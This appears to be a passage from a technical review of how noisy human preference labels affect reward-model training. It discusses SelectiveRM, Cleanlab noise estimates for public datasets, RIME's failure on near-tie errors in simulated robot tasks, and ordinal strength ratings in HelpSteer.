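The better reward models produced safer language models. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 79% of the adversarial prompts in HarmBench with CleanRM, 75% with TrainRef and 67% without correction, according to an AI judge.

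People supplied the HelpSteer ratings, so the ratings presumably contain errors. The experiment treats these errors as correct labels in both training and testing, so a method that corrected them would score lower.

### Discarding labels that disagree with similar responses

Earlier in the year, the same group published SelectiveRM, a method that needs no clean labels, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). SelectiveRM matches the noisy labels with the reward model's predictions for similar responses, but leaves out the worst matches. If the developer thinks 20% of labels are wrong, it matches 80% of the data and ignores the rest.

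SelectiveRM relies on the assumption that similar responses deserve similar scores, so a label that differs from those on similar responses is probably wrong. This suits isolated mistakes, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors look like a systematic pattern. A preference for length is such a pattern. If annotators approve most long, wrong answers, an annotator's correct rejection of one will differ from the labels on similar answers, and SelectiveRM may discard the correct label.

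The theorem bounds the error only on the examples that the method keeps. Its proof assumes a symmetric, bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, but the experiments use cross-entropy loss, which has none of these properties.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM with errors added at a fixed rate for each class, 20% in the main experiment. They motivate the method with instance-dependent noise and cite an earlier protocol for adding it. If that protocol is the standard generator, its errors do not depend on the response when there are only two labels. SelectiveRM is designed to find scattered errors among mostly correct neighbours. It raised R² on HelpSteer from 0.09 to 0.31, and the next best method reached 0.28. On UltraFeedback it led the next best method by only 0.005.

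The *CleanRM* experiments also included SelectiveRM, this time with errors that depended on the response. SelectiveRM scored 0.29, 0.46 and 0.77 on the three datasets. CleanRM, helped by its clean labels, scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher.

### Where the noise estimates for public datasets come from

Pan and colleagues also published noise estimates for five public datasets: 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which consists of comparisons from Reddit. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. The paper reports no human check of the flagged labels.

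The two high figures are probably weak evidence about annotators. HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons, but SelectiveRM scores single responses. The paper counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, which suggests that each winner was labeled "good" and each loser "bad". Like the harmlessness labels described earlier, such labels can be wrong even if every vote was correct, and Cleanlab could flag the wrong ones.

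The low estimates may understate the error rate. A model that learns annotators' shared biases from the labels will assign high probability to the resulting errors, so Cleanlab will not flag them. Pan and colleagues cite the low estimates as a reason to treat the labels in three of these datasets as correct. That is reasonable if the errors are careless mistakes, but not if they come from a bias towards long or confident answers.

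### Errors near ties in simulated robot tasks

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains simulated robots on comparisons between short clips of their behaviour. It fits a reward model with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for language models. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested whether methods built for random errors can handle errors that depend on the clips. They generated labels with a program that had access to the true rewards, then corrupted between 10% and 40% of them.

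They mainly tested RIME, which compares each label with the current reward model's prediction. It keeps the labels that fit the prediction and reverses those that strongly contradict it. RIME measures the contradiction as the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. Errors near a tie are hard to catch this way, because the measure is only 0.8 when that probability is 45%, compared with 3.0 when it is 5%.

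Li and colleagues tested this by reversing every label where the two predicted rewards differed by less than a threshold. On a running task with 30% of labels wrong, the robot's average final score was 473 with random errors and 182 with these near-tie errors. On a walking task with 10% wrong, the score was slightly higher with near-tie errors (918) than with random ones (848). Each average comes from five runs whose scores varied widely, so only the large differences are informative.

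This near-tie noise is harsher than the boundary-consistent noise in Menon and colleagues' proofs, which require the two flip rates to sum to less than 1, because here both rates are 1 near a tie and 0 elsewhere. Which pairs count as near ties also depends on the reward model being trained, so the flipped labels change as it learns. The results therefore do not contradict the proofs, but they show that a filter built for random errors can fail when errors cluster near ties.

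A filter such as RIME can even do harm. In 94% of the settings on the running task, RIME was not the best of the four methods tested, although the other three had no mechanism for handling noise. The same was true in 63% and 56% of the settings on the two walking tasks.

Li and colleagues assume that the flip rate does not depend on the order of the two clips, so most of their noise types cannot represent a bias towards one kind of response, and neither can FA-DPO. Their formula for one noise type breaks this assumption by making errors more likely when the first clip has the larger joint forces. If the forces differ by 3 units, the flip rate is 0.8 when the clip with larger forces comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. This describes a position effect more than a bias about the clips themselves.

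In another experiment, vision-language models replaced the program and judged pictures. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly when the pictures were similar. The robot still learned fairly well, scoring −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. On a harder football task, the smallest model was wrong 46.3% of the time and the robot did not learn. The pole result supports the near-tie assumption for one AI judge on one easy task.

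### Training on human ratings of strength

When people rate how much better one response is than another, their ratings allow a test without planted errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, where people rated pairs of responses from −3 to 3. They assumed that an annotator perceives the difference in reward between the two responses with some random error, then picks the rating whose range contains the perceived difference. They fitted the thresholds between these ranges together with the rewards.

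For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in each direction, and A is ahead by 1. Annotators then rate A "slightly better" 24% of the time, "better" 26% and "much better" 12%. They see no difference 20% of the time and prefer B 18% of the time. Errors depend only on the gap between the two responses, as in other near-tie models.

A developer with many ratings per pair could test this assumption. In the example, the odds of a rating of at least "slightly better" for A are 2.7 times the odds of at least "better", and that ratio would be the same for every pair if the assumption holds. This test would not detect a length bias that acts like a bonus to the longer response's reward, which can also go undetected in ordinary votes.

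Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones, using three language models, two training sets and two benchmarks. The version of their method with the same thresholds in both directions had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations. In 11 of the 12, it beat the simpler method that treats each rating as a fixed probability that the label is correct, for example 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. This is some evidence against reading ratings directly as confidence scores.

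The version with equal thresholds also beat the one with separate thresholds in 10 of 12 combinations. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are symmetric, but the equal-threshold version also has fewer parameters to learn, which could explain part of its advantage. This symmetry concerns the positions of the two responses, not their length or style.

They report that their model made 282 mistakes, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The average reward gap on those mistakes was also smaller, at 0.5 compared with 3.8, but unlike the number of mistakes, the gap depends on the reward scale. The two models can use different scales, and the new method penalises large thresholds, which keeps its rewards small.

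They also added two kinds of artificial error to the human ratings, neither of which depends on the responses. Moving every rating by one level hardly changed the results, and replacing a quarter of the ratings with random ones did little harm.

On RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks, reward models trained on human ratings still often favored style over correctness. The benchmark's hard comparisons pair a correct response in a plain style with a wrong one that is longer or has more formatting, and its easy comparisons reverse the styles. Afsharrad and colleagues report results for 36 reward models, one for each combination of method, language model and training set. On the hard comparisons, 34 of them chose the correct response less than half the time. On the easy ones, accuracy ranged from 69% to 91%.

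All the methods, including the new one, let the style of a response influence its reward, and modelling the strength of people's preferences did not remove that influence. But these results do not prove that most annotators would choose the wrong response in the hard comparisons. As with the preference for lists described earlier, annotators may favour style only slightly even if the reward model's choices look heavily biased.
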